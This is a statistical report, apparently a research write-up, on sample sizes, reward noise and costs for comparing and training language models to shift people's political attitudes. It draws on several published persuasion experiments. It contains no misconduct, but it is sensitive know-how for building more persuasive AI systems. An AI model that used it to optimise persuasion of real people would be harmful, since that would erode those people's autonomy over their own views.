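Researchers long avoided asking the same question twice in one survey. They worried that the first question might draw attention to the topic or reveal the study's purpose, and that people might stick to their first answer to appear consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested these concerns in six studies. They found that designs with repeated questions tended to give the same results as ordinary ones, but more precisely. By January 2025, at least 88 studies had cited them to justify asking the question before the treatment.

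Jordan and colleagues then repeated the test on a much larger scale. All 13,163 respondents took part in six short experiments, and for each person, software randomly chose two of the six to run without a first question. Asking first did shrink the measured effects, by an average of 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). Sixteen of the 18 individual estimates (six experiments in three samples) showed a reduction. With samples of equal size, asking first also cut the standard error by a median of 49%.

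The trade-off is less favorable for a persuasion reward. In half of these experiments, everyone answered two versions of a question, such as one about "welfare" and one about "assistance to the poor", and each person served as their own comparison. This can't work for conversations about a single policy, because the first conversation would still influence the respondent during the second. In the other three experiments, where each person saw only one version, effects shrank by 21% and the standard error typically fell by about 41%. The ratio of effect to standard error therefore still rose by about a third, which is equivalent to having 80% more respondents.

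With a correlation of 0.73, though, a first rating reduces the noise by only about 31%. If asking first also shrank the effect of an AI conversation by the same 21%, it would help as much as adding about 30% more respondents. This gain is much smaller than the 1 − ρ² formula implies.

Shrinkage might not harm training if it affected every candidate equally, since the ranking would stay the same. It would matter if asking first weakened some kinds of argument more than others. Jordan and colleagues' estimates for individual experiments range from a 56% reduction to a 77% increase, but most are too imprecise to show whether the real differences are nearly that large. The experiment on genetically modified organisms came closest to comparing two messages directly, since one group read a favorable case and the other an unfavorable one. The gap between the groups shrank by 10 to 20%, depending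 on the sample.

Putting more questions between the two ratings doesn't seem to help. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance and found that effects shrank very slightly more when the ratings were further apart. Many respondents misjudged whether they had changed their answer. Half of those who gave a different answer the second time said their view had stayed about the same. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who judged their own change correctly, which would make sense if they remembered their first answer and stuck to it. But the treatment itself affects who judges correctly, so Jordan and colleagues consider this only suggestive.

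Before the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues showed people their own first rating and asked them to explain it in writing, which made it unusually easy to remember. This could have made people more reluctant to change their rating than the respondents in Jordan and colleagues' surveys, so the published effects of AI persuasion may be too small. Nobody has tested this by running the same conversations without a first rating.

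Asking for a rating before the treatment can also shrink the sample. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes the sample stays the same size. A longer questionnaire may lead some people to quit, and each person lost reduces the gain. In the 2025 experiments, however, people gave their first rating before the software assigned them to an arm, so anyone who quit at that point made the sample smaller without making the arms less comparable.

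## How many respondents a comparison needs

To tell apart two candidates whose persuasion effects differ by 2 points, a developer needs about 900 respondents for each. If they differ by 1 point, it takes about 3,500 each. These figures assume a residual standard deviation (σ) of 15 points, roughly what the 2025 persuasion experiments achieved with the help of a first rating. A developer needs a clear winner to know whether a new version of the model persuades better than the old one, but training doesn't necessarily need one at every update.

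### The formula

Suppose *n* people talk with one candidate and *n* other people talk with another. The difference between the two groups' mean final ratings has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). The required *n* depends on the error rate the developer will accept.

By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between candidates that are equally persuasive. This 5% is the significance level, α (alpha). On a bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the center, half on each side, so a difference counts as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This threshold is written z₁₋α/₂.

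The developer also wants to find a real difference when there is one. Let δ (delta) be the smallest difference worth finding. If the true difference is δ, the estimates from many repeated experiments would scatter around δ. If δ equals exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of those estimates fall below the threshold and the test misses the difference half the time. For 80% of them to clear it, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero. That 80% is the statistical power, or 1 − β, where β (beta) is the chance of a miss, and the 0.84 is z₁₋β. Altogether, δ has to be 2.8 standard errors:

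$$\delta = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Solving for the number of people in each arm gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

| True difference (δ) | People per arm, σ = 15 | People per arm, σ = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,530 | 9,810 |
| 2 points | 883 | 2,450 |
| 3 points | 392 | 1,090 |
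| 5 points | 141 | 392 |

Halving the difference quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by δ². Detecting the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o takes fewer than 300 people per arm. Detecting the information prompt's 2.3-point advantage over the basic prompt takes about 670, and the 0.4 points from personalization about 22,000. Raising power from 80% to 90% adds a third to each of these numbers.

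List, Sadoff and Wagner (2010) derive the same formula for economists in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* and observe that many economists simply put at least 30 people in each group. With σ at 15 points, 30 people per group can reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. That might be enough to show that a strong AI persuader works at all, but it is too few people to choose between two of them.

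### Planning before σ is known

Researchers have to guess σ before they run an experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) planned to have 1,500 UK adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot. One arm received no disclosure, another saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion. A pilot gave a raw standard deviation of 24.5 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed that the first rating would explain 45% of the variance, so σ would be 24.5 × √0.55, or about 18.2. With 500 people per arm, this gives 80% power to detect a difference of 3.2 points.

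The published confidence intervals imply a σ of about 19.5, which is higher than planned. Because sample size grows with the square of σ, achieving the planned precision would have taken 15% more people. The study used policies on which AI had been especially persuasive, and strong persuasion spreads people's ratings out, which may explain the higher σ.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) also describes a plan for 500 people per arm. The researchers wanted 90% power to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, or about 5 points if their five-point scale were converted to run from 0 to 100. They assumed that what they already knew about respondents would explain half the variance. If it had explained none, the power would have been about 66%. They also say they had no scientific justification for choosing that difference. This is common, and the formula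 can't supply the difference, so someone has to decide how small an improvement is still worth finding.

### A null result that was worth having

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on persuasive dialogues. The gain was 0.26 points, with a standard error of 0.22, even though the comparison used 9,577 conversations with fine-tuned models and 9,760 with the others.

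This experiment had 80% power to detect a gain of about 0.6 points (2.8 times the standard error). If the true gain was 0.26 points, its power was about 22%. Reaching 80% power for a gain that small would take about 54,000 people per arm, more than all three 2025 experiments combined.

(Those 54,000 come from treating 0.26 as the true gain, which it probably isn't. The true gain could be zero, in which case no sample would be large enough.)

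The experiment was large enough to make a gain of even 1 point from this kind of fine-tuning very unlikely, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.69. A developer hoping for 2 points doesn't need a larger experiment. Spending five times as much to find out whether the gain is 0.26 or zero would be hard to justify.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's null result for the AI label is less informative. They ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible differences all lie within limits chosen in advance, here 3.7 points either way. The label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, and the 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, fell within those limits. This supports their conclusion that the label hardly mattered compared with the chatbot's effect of about 13 points. But two training candidates with the same result could still differ by about 2 points, which would matter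 to a developer.

### Why yes/no answers cost more

If half of respondents support a policy, and a yes counts as 100 and a no as 0, the standard deviation of their answers is 50 points. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes 15.7 × 50² / 2², or about 9,800 people per arm, compared with 883 for ratings with a standard deviation of 15 points.

The comparison is a little unfair to yes/no questions. The 883 relies on a first rating. Without one, the 2025 ratings had a standard deviation of about 22, and the comparison would need 1,900 people per arm. A 2-point rise in the mean rating also tends to move more than 2% of people across the midpoint. If ratings follow a bell curve centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 22, raising the mean to 52 raises support from 50% to 53.6%, which takes about 3,000 people per arm to detect. In this example, recording only which side people are on therefore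 requires about 1,100 extra respondents per arm rather than 8,900.

Some outcomes are yes/no, such as a vote or a purchase. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22.4% of people chose a sponsored option in one condition and 26.8% in another, a difference that was far from significant after correction for multiple tests. By List and colleagues' formula for yes/no outcomes, detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,500 people per condition even without a correction. In a third condition 61.2% chose the sponsored option, and about 30 people per condition would be enough to distinguish that from 26.8%.

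### Comparing many candidates

A developer will usually have more than two candidates. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and comparing each pair adds another chance of a false positive. Even if all eight were equally persuasive, the gap between the best and worst scores would be significant in an uncorrected 5% test about half the time.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 28 tests, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3.12 standard errors, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,770 people per arm, twice the 883 needed for a single test. Using one candidate as a baseline and comparing the other seven only with it would take about 1,400 per arm.

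Corrections also reject real improvements. In one round of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of eight prompts about 3,200 conversations. A prompt that let the model choose freely among all the persuasion strategies beat the basic prompt by 0.86 points. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the prompts were equally good, was 0.028. With seven comparisons, the Bonferroni limit is 0.007, so a developer who applied it would have discarded this prompt. In each of the other three rounds, the prompt beat the basic one by a statistically significant margin, between 1.3 and 1.9 points.

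The Holm method is a little more forgiving, because it applies the full Bonferroni penalty only to the smallest p-value and relaxes the limit for each one after that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned their two main comparisons at a 2.5% level because they used this method. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient still. It limits the share of false alarms among the differences it accepts, rather than the chance of any false alarm at all. This would often suit a developer who is screening candidates and plans to test the best ones again. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues applied the method to 14 characteristics of respondents that might have changed the AI's advantage over human persuaders. Only starting attitude and prior knowledge of the issue passed.

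The same experiments show why a few good scores in a long list mean little. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders, and three of the estimates were above the AI's with p-values under 0.05. If all 318 people had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results, so there's no reason to think the three were better than the AI.

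Checking one comparison repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests after every 200 respondents, stops if the difference is significant and otherwise recruits more. With five checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. List and colleagues describe designs that limit this risk by fixing the checkpoints in advance and using stricter thresholds at each.

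### Differences between groups

Testing whether a candidate works better on some people than on others takes more respondents than testing whether it works. Suppose half the respondents are young and half are old. The estimated effect within each group is noisier because it uses only half the sample, and the difference between the two estimates combines their errors. Its standard error is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a 2-point difference between the age groups' effects therefore takes four times as many respondents as detecting a 2-point overall effect, and most age differences will be smaller than the overall effect.

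The fine-tuning experiment had this problem too. It also tested a reward model that chose the replies, and researchers randomly combined the two methods so that the same conversations measured both. This design is efficient for estimating the separate effects, each of which had a standard error of 0.22. But the estimate of how much more the reward model helped on a fine-tuned model was −0.26 with a standard error of 0.44, so the true difference could easily be half a point in either direction.

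*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a plan with the same structure. Its experiment crossed two kinds of message (informational or persuasive) with two kinds of sender (human or AI), with 450 people in each combination. In simulations, this gave practically 100% power to detect the separate effects of message and sender, but 90% power to detect an interaction, where the effect of one depends on the other. The simulations relied on a pretest in which the interaction was unusually strong, more than half as large as the separate effects.

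### Several ratings from one person

A study can recruit fewer people if each is willing to discuss more than one policy. The main attitude comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026 pooled 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, about four each. But four ratings from one person give a developer less information than ratings from four different people, because some people are generally easier to persuade than others.

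The standard correction multiplies the required number of ratings by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho_c$$

Here *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ_c is the intraclass correlation, the share of the leftover variance that one person's ratings have in common. (It isn't the correlation between first and final ratings.) If ρ_c is 0.3 and everyone has four conversations, the design effect is 1.9. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes about 1,680 conversations per arm instead of 883, but only 420 people per arm. Adding more conversations per person soon helps little, because one person's ratings, however many, can't give more precision than single ratings from 1/0.3, or about 3.3, people.

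This penalty applies when each person talks with the same candidate every time. If software splits each person's conversations evenly between the two candidates, a persuadable person raises both scores and the effect cancels. The multiplier becomes 1 − ρ_c, or 0.7 in this example, so about 620 conversations per arm are enough. This reduction depends on one conversation not affecting the next. List and colleagues warn that people who go through several treatments may respond differently to the later ones. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for a sugar tax may well be warier when it argues about immigration.

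Human persuaders create clusters as well. In 2026, 56 elite debaters held 1,030 conversations, about 18 each, and each debater's skill affects all of their conversations. But with a spread between persuaders (τ) of about 0.7 points and a σ of 15, the intraclass correlation is only 0.002. The design effect is therefore about 1.04, which means that clustering raises the number of respondents needed by only about 4%.

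When they do have something in common, more clusters are better than bigger ones. List and colleagues work through an example with 1,000 people per arm, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and an intraclass correlation of 0.1. With 50 groups of 20, the power is 75%. With 20 groups of 50, it's 45%. (Their sentence lists the two figures in the opposite order, but their formula gives this one.)

### Effects that vary by issue

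The issues in an experiment behave like clusters, because a candidate that is better on average may not be better on every policy. Let ω (omega) be the standard deviation of the true difference between two candidates from one issue to another. If a developer spreads *n* people per arm evenly over *J* randomly chosen issues, the standard error of the average difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\omega^2}{J}}$$

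Adding respondents shrinks only the first term. If one candidate is 2 points better on average and ω is 1.5, it will still be worse on roughly one issue in eleven. With 883 people per arm discussing the same issue, the standard error is 1.66 points, and even an unlimited number of people would only reduce it to 1.5. If the same 883 people discuss 60 issues, it falls to 0.74. The extra issues cost almost nothing, so a developer who wants a generally persuasive model has little reason to test it on just one.

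An experiment that spreads its respondents over many issues gives very little information about any one of them. The 2025 fine-tuning experiment used 697 policy positions, which leaves about 14 people per issue in each arm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used 60 issues, with about eight people per arm on each. They report that disclosing the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion on all 60, but a difference based on eight people per arm has a standard error of almost 10 points. To get usable estimates, they used a model that pulls each issue's result toward the overall average, and with so few people that pull would be strong. Sixty negative estimates are therefore much weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments with the same result.

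Their comparison of larger groups of issues is easier to interpret. They split the 60 issues in half by how far AI had moved opinion on them in the earlier experiments. The disclosure clearly reduced persuasion on both halves, by 6.2 points on the less persuadable issues and 7.6 on the others. With about 250 people per arm in each half, the 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure had a larger effect on one half than on the other.

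## What the noise does to a training update

Suppose one message is truly 2 points more persuasive than another, and a developer shows each to one person. With a residual standard deviation (σ) of 15 points, the better message gets the higher adjusted rating with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2}{15\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.54$$

where Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. To be right 90% of the time, the developer needs about 185 people for each message.

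That is far fewer than the 883 people per message needed to detect the same difference with 80% power. The larger sample is needed because reaching statistical significance is a stricter requirement than choosing the better message. With 883 people per message, the better one scores higher 99.7% of the time, but its lead is significant only 80% of the time.

Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, argue that significance is the wrong standard for marketers who have to send one of two versions anyway. A false alarm does no harm if the versions are equally good, and the wrong choice does little harm if they differ slightly. By their formulas, if *n* people rate each of two candidates whose true effects have a spread of τ, a developer who chooses the one with the higher mean gets a share τ/√(τ² + σ²/*n*) of the gain from always choosing correctly.

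| People per message | Better message wins, if it leads by 2 points | Share of the possible gain, if τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 13% |
| 50 | 75% | 69% |
| 185 | 90% | 88% |
| 883 | 99.7% | 97% |

Fifty people per message provide more than two-thirds of the gain, assuming that switching from one version to the other is free.

### From ratings to a gradient

In reinforcement learning, the training procedure estimates the policy gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the average reward fastest. For a batch of *B* texts, a simple estimate is

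$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Here π_θ(y_i) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes the text y_i. The bracket is the text's reward minus the batch average, and the term after it is the direction of change in θ that makes the text more probable. An update is therefore a sum of these directions, each weighted by the value in its bracket.

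If ratings had no noise, the weights would have a standard deviation of τ. Adding independent noise raises their variance from τ² to τ² + σ², and the variance of the gradient estimate grows by about the same factor:

$$\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{\tau^2} = 1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

With σ = 15 and τ = 2, this is 1 + 225/4, or about 57. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, the developer needs about 57 times as many conversations for an equally precise update. The factor is 10 if the candidates' spread, τ, is 5 points, 226 if it is 1 point, and about 460 if it is 0.7 points, the estimate for human persuaders of one type.

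The formula rests on several assumptions:

- random assignment makes the noise unrelated to the text;
- every text has the same σ and its own respondent;
- persuasive texts don't have systematically larger gradients than weak ones;
- even with perfect ratings, a single text would reveal little about the best overall direction.

If the last assumption fails, the factor is larger than 57. The assumption of a constant σ is also doubtful, since strong persuasion spreads ratings out. The biggest uncertainty is τ, which the published persuasion experiments don't report for texts within a training batch.

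Group Relative Policy Optimization divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, but this doesn't remove the noise. In a large group with τ = 2, a text that is truly 2 points above average would get a weight of 1 if the ratings were perfect. With real ratings, the standard deviation is about 15.1, so the text's average weight falls to 0.13, while noise keeps the group's weights as large overall as before.

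Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate how closely an update points in the right direction. They use the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when the two agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For an unbiased estimate, its expected value is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where ν (nu), the noise scale, is the variance from a single output divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Suppose ν would be 100 with perfect ratings. A batch of 1,000 conversations then gives a cosine of 0.95. Real ratings raise ν to about 5,700, and the cosine drops to 0.39. The update still tends to help, but most of the movement is in useless directions.

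A developer can remove some of the noise with a better baseline, by subtracting a predicted reward for each respondent instead of the same average from every reward. Wei and colleagues studied critics, networks trained to predict future reward, in control tasks, mathematics and computer work. Across more than 1,200 training runs, methods with a critic generally did better at small batch sizes, and those without one often caught up at larger sizes. In a persuasion study, adjusting for the first rating removes much of the noise that a critic would remove, and the σ of 15 already includes that reduction. To reduce the noise much further, a critic would have to predict how receptive each person is.

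### Why each update needn't be significant

Small updates can add up to reliable progress even if each one is unreliable. So not every update needs 883 people per candidate, even though with fewer the developer can't know whether that particular update improved the model.

A model might use two styles of argument, one of them truly 2 points better. For each update, ten people hear each style, and the developer shifts the model toward the higher-scoring style in proportion to the measured difference. That difference has a standard error of 6.7 points, so 38% of the updates go the wrong way. Out of 88 updates, about five would rest on a statistically significant difference, one of them in the wrong direction. Yet the 88 updates together use 880 people per style, and their sum points the right way 99.7% of the time, which is no worse than one large test of the same size would do.

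McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why this works for neural networks too. With the best step size for each batch, the expected progress from one update is

$$\frac{\text{maximum progress}}{1+\nu/B}$$

in a simplified version of their model. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it doubles the progress, so two small updates achieve about as much as one update with twice the data. When the batch is much larger, extra data makes little difference. Halfway to the maximum, the batch size equals the noise scale.

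Recent results for language models fit this account. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with batches of 512 to 32,768 responses. Plotted against the total number of responses used, the learning curves nearly coincided for batches of up to 8,192 responses, but the two largest batch sizes did not follow this pattern.

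The comparison works only if the developer also adjusts the learning rate, which controls the step size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch without adjusting the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same score. Their rewards came from checkable answers, which are much less noisy than survey ratings. Under McCandlish and colleagues' model, noisier rewards would extend the range over which batch size hardly matters, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

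The total information a developer collects over the whole run is therefore what matters. If training would require 10,000 conversations in small batches with perfect ratings, it would require about 570,000 with real ratings at τ = 2. The developer could divide these into a few large updates or many small ones.

### How much noise training has survived

Researchers have also corrupted rewards on purpose to see whether training still works. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modeled a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. They defined *J* as the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *J* is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the eventual result. If *J* is zero, training does not systematically improve the model, and if *J* is negative, the model gets worse. Their experiments with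 a small model writing Python programs showed the predicted reversal when *J* crossed zero.

Learning may take a long time, because its speed in that model is roughly proportional to *J*, other things being equal. With a 2-point difference and one person per text, the better text wins 54% of comparisons and loses 46%. Treating each comparison as a pass-or-fail check gives a *J* of about 0.08, compared with 1 for a perfect checker.

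In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested several levels of noise while training models to write short programs. In the main experiment, they inverted the test results for a whole group of answers at once. Inverting 20% of groups lowered the average score by less than 1 percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about 2 points, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

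This is only partly reassuring for a developer using survey answers. An error rate of 46% is beyond the range in which Plesner and colleagues saw small losses. Respondents' noise also affects each text separately, and that kind seems to do more damage. At an error rate of 10%, one of the models reached a best score of 0.891 when errors hit whole groups together, but 0.864 when they hit individual answers. (Most of these comparisons used only one or two training runs per setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

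### When the errors don't average out

Averaging removes random errors, but it can't remove bias. Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of a gradient as

$$\text{squared bias} + \frac{V}{B}$$

where *V* is the variance contributed by one output. A larger batch shrinks only the second term. Suppose a certain style earns 1 extra point because respondents feel they ought to agree, without finding it more convincing. With 50 people, noise hides that point. With 50,000, the developer can measure it precisely, and training will reliably favor the style.

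Large steps cause a different problem. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models for longer reasoning tasks, gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from an update with step size η (eta):

$$\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\left(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\right)\right)$$

Here *g* is the true gradient, *L* limits how quickly the gradient can change, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is *B*/ν for an unbiased estimate. The bound becomes negative if the step is too large, and more noise lowers the step size at which this happens. In the invented batch of 1,000 conversations, the largest step that the bound guarantees to be safe is about a sixth as large with real ratings as with perfect ones. McCandlish and colleagues similarly find that a step more than twice the optimal size may make the model worse.

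Wei and colleagues point out that popular optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes, largely ignore a gradient's overall size. An update that is mostly noise can therefore change the model as much as a precise one, so a developer can't rely on the optimizer to make noisy updates smaller.

Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. In the example with two styles, later updates can correct an early error because people still hear both. But if a few large updates nearly eliminate the better style, the model rarely produces it and gets few new ratings for it. In an extreme case in Rad and colleagues' model, training can't bring back a kind of answer whose probability has fallen to zero.

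### False winners

Choosing the best-scoring of many candidates tends to exaggerate its advantage. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally persuasive messages with 200 respondents each. Each message's mean score has a standard error of 15/√200, or 1.06 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning message looks about 2 points better than average, although its true advantage is zero.

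When the messages do differ, the winner's lead is part real and part luck. Let *s* be a candidate's standard error. As with the campaign ads, the measured advantages have a variance of τ² + *s*², of which only τ² comes from real differences. If both parts follow bell curves, the best estimate of the true advantage is the measured one multiplied by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. With τ = 1 and *s* = 1.06, the shrinkage factor is 0.47, so a message that scored 3 points above average probably has a true effect about 1.4 points above average.

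| True spread between candidates (τ) | Measured lead of the best of 20 | Its true lead, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 points | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 point | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 points | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The measured lead is a poor guide to whether testing was worthwhile, because it is only 0.7 points higher when τ is 1 than when all the messages are equal. A developer can estimate τ from the scatter of all the scores, but only roughly, because there are just 20 of them and they are noisy.

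Shrinkage can change the ranking of candidate messages only when they have different numbers of respondents. If τ is 1, a message that scored 4 points above average with 50 respondents has an estimated advantage of 0.7 points. One that scored 2 points above average with 400 respondents has an estimated advantage of 1.3 points, so it is the better choice.

Retesting the winning message on new people gives an unbiased estimate of its effect, because the second test's results played no part in choosing it. The retest should also include the message that the winner would replace, in case attitudes have shifted since the first test. Pooling the answers from both tests would bring back part of the original exaggeration.

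Shrinkage is most severe when each text has only one respondent. With τ = 2 and σ = 15, the factor is 4/229, less than 2%. A conversation that ended 20 points above the predicted rating would on average be 0.35 points more persuasive than usual. That is close to the 0.26 points that Hackenburg and colleagues gained by training on their most successful conversations, but the true spread between those conversations is unknown and the match may be a coincidence.

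### Sending more people to the leading candidates

Giving every candidate the same number of respondents spends a lot of money on poor candidates. Adaptive allocation starts with equal groups, then assigns more respondents to the candidates that are doing well. Thompson sampling, a common version, assigns new respondents to each candidate in proportion to the estimated probability that it is the best.

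Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, compared this method with equal allocation in 10,000 simulated experiments, each with nine options and 1,000 observations collected in ten rounds.

| Success rates of the options | Best option found, adaptive | Best option found, equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| One at 20%, the rest at 10% | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| One at 20%, one at 18%, the rest at 10% | 71.5% | 63.5% |
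| One at 11%, the rest at 10% | 19.3% | 18.0% |

Adaptive allocation found the best option more often, and measured its success rate more precisely, when that option was far better than the others. When the options were nearly equal, adaptive allocation was hardly any better at finding the best one and estimated its success rate less precisely.

Leads between persuasion candidates fall between the clear winner's lead of about 0.28 standard deviations and the narrow winner's lead of about 0.03. With a σ of 15, a 2-point lead is 0.13 standard deviations, and a 1-point lead is half that. Adaptive allocation would therefore help to discard weak candidates, but it might not distinguish the best two.

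The researchers saw both patterns in a real survey about the wording of ballot measures. One wording of a right-to-work law, which would ban compulsory union membership, took an early lead and was assigned to 721 of the 1,000 respondents. In the parallel test of minimum-wage proposals, several wordings were about equally popular, so there was no clear winner.

Simple averages from an adaptive experiment can be biased. If a candidate's early results are low by chance, the experiment assigns it fewer respondents, which leaves less data to correct the error, so its average tends to be too low. Offer-Westort and colleagues correct for this by weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability of the assignment that produced it. This removes the bias, but the uneven weights can make the estimates noisier.

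Choosing the option with the higher score exaggerates its success rate under both adaptive and equal allocation. *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design* revisits an example in the article's appendix, with two options that both succeed half the time. The option that happened to do better showed an average success rate of 71% with adaptive allocation and 75% with equal allocation.

Changes over time can also distort the results. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* considers a trial in which success rates rise for everyone. The leading candidate gets most of its respondents late, when ratings are higher, so it looks better than it is. If a news story made a sugar tax more popular halfway through a test, the candidate leading at the time would benefit most. EGAP suggests assigning some people in fixed proportions in every round, then using weights to correct the comparison.

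Two rounds may be enough for a developer. Offer-Westort and colleagues found that adding a second round produced the largest gain in precision. The second round can also serve as the retest if the developer analyzes the new respondents separately. More rounds are of limited use during training because each update changes the model people are evaluating.

### A training experiment with no detectable gain

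*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that trains directly on measured attitude change. For each of ten political statements, 835 US participants rated the statement, read a text about it and rated the statement again. The researchers averaged each person's ten changes in rating.

Software randomly assigned participants to five arms. The control group read neutral sentences, and another group read texts by GPT-4. The other three arms used versions of the same small language model: one before any training in persuasion, one trained to imitate persuasive arguments, and one trained to imitate them and then trained further by preference optimization. Preference optimization shows a model pairs of texts and makes the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser.

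Imitation training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added only 0.03, far from statistical significance. (The GPT-4 texts did no better than the neutral sentences. Since other experiments have found clear effects for messages by similar models, something about these texts or this procedure may have made persuasion harder to detect.)

As Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent. With 175 and 176 people in the two arms, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. Preference optimization could have added a gain most of the size of the one from imitation training without the difference reaching significance. The comparison had 80% power only for gains of about 0.30 standard deviations or more.

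The pairs came from data that Anthropic published in 2024 with *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Three people had read each argument and rated its claim from 1 to 7 before and after, and most changed their rating by one step or not at all. Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim whose rating changes differed by more than 2 steps. They don't state how many people's ratings each pair used, but they calculated the change separately for each row of the data, from one initial and one final rating, which suggests that each argument's change came from a single rater.

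If so, many of the labels were probably wrong. A difference of three steps is equivalent to 50 points on a 0 to 100 scale. With τ = 2, σ = 15 and one rater per argument, shrinkage reduces this to an expected true difference of 0.9 points, and the argument labelled more persuasive is actually the less persuasive one in about 38% of such pairs. If the same difference came from averages of three raters, the error rate would be about 18%. These figures are rough because changes on a seven-step scale don't follow a bell curve. The arguments also came from people and several models, so their true spread may have been larger than 2 points, which would make the labels more reliable.

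Dalmiere and colleagues suggest other explanations. The model may already have learned most of what it could from the data during imitation training, especially since both stages used the same collection of arguments. Preference optimization also rewards the model for favoring one text over another rather than for increasing the average attitude change.

Imitation training used the claims and arguments without the ratings, so its success doesn't show that the ratings were informative. Only preference optimization depended on which argument had moved people more. Training on pairs based on a few hundred raters per argument would help show whether noisy labels or the method itself caused the result.

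## What respondents and updates cost

At $4 per respondent, it costs about $7,000 to compare two candidates whose persuasion effects differ by 2 points. A training run with half a million conversations costs about $2 million. Let *c* be the price per respondent, *n* the number of people in each arm, *B* the number of respondents per update and *U* the number of updates. If each respondent has one conversation,

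$$\text{comparison} = 2nc \qquad \text{update} = Bc \qquad \text{run} = UBc$$

With a residual standard deviation (σ) of 15 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two arms takes 883 people per arm, which costs $7,064 at $4 per person. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 3,530 per arm and costs $28,240. An update on 512 conversations costs $2,048, so 1,000 updates cost just over $2 million. These figures cover only the ratings, not salaries or the computing needed to change the model's parameters.

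### The price of one rating

Most of the cost is paying respondents for their time. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, respondents spent an average of nine minutes in conversation, plus time on a writing test and on questions before and after the conversation. A developer who wants only a reward could drop some of those questions, so five minutes for the rest of the survey seems reasonable, for a total of 14 minutes.

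Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through the panel company Prolific. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay at least $8 an hour, and the company recommends at least $12. Its own fee is 42.857% of that pay for companies and 33.3% for universities and nonprofits. A company that pays $12 an hour for 14 minutes therefore spends

$$\$12 \times \frac{14}{60} \times 1.42857 = \$4.00$$

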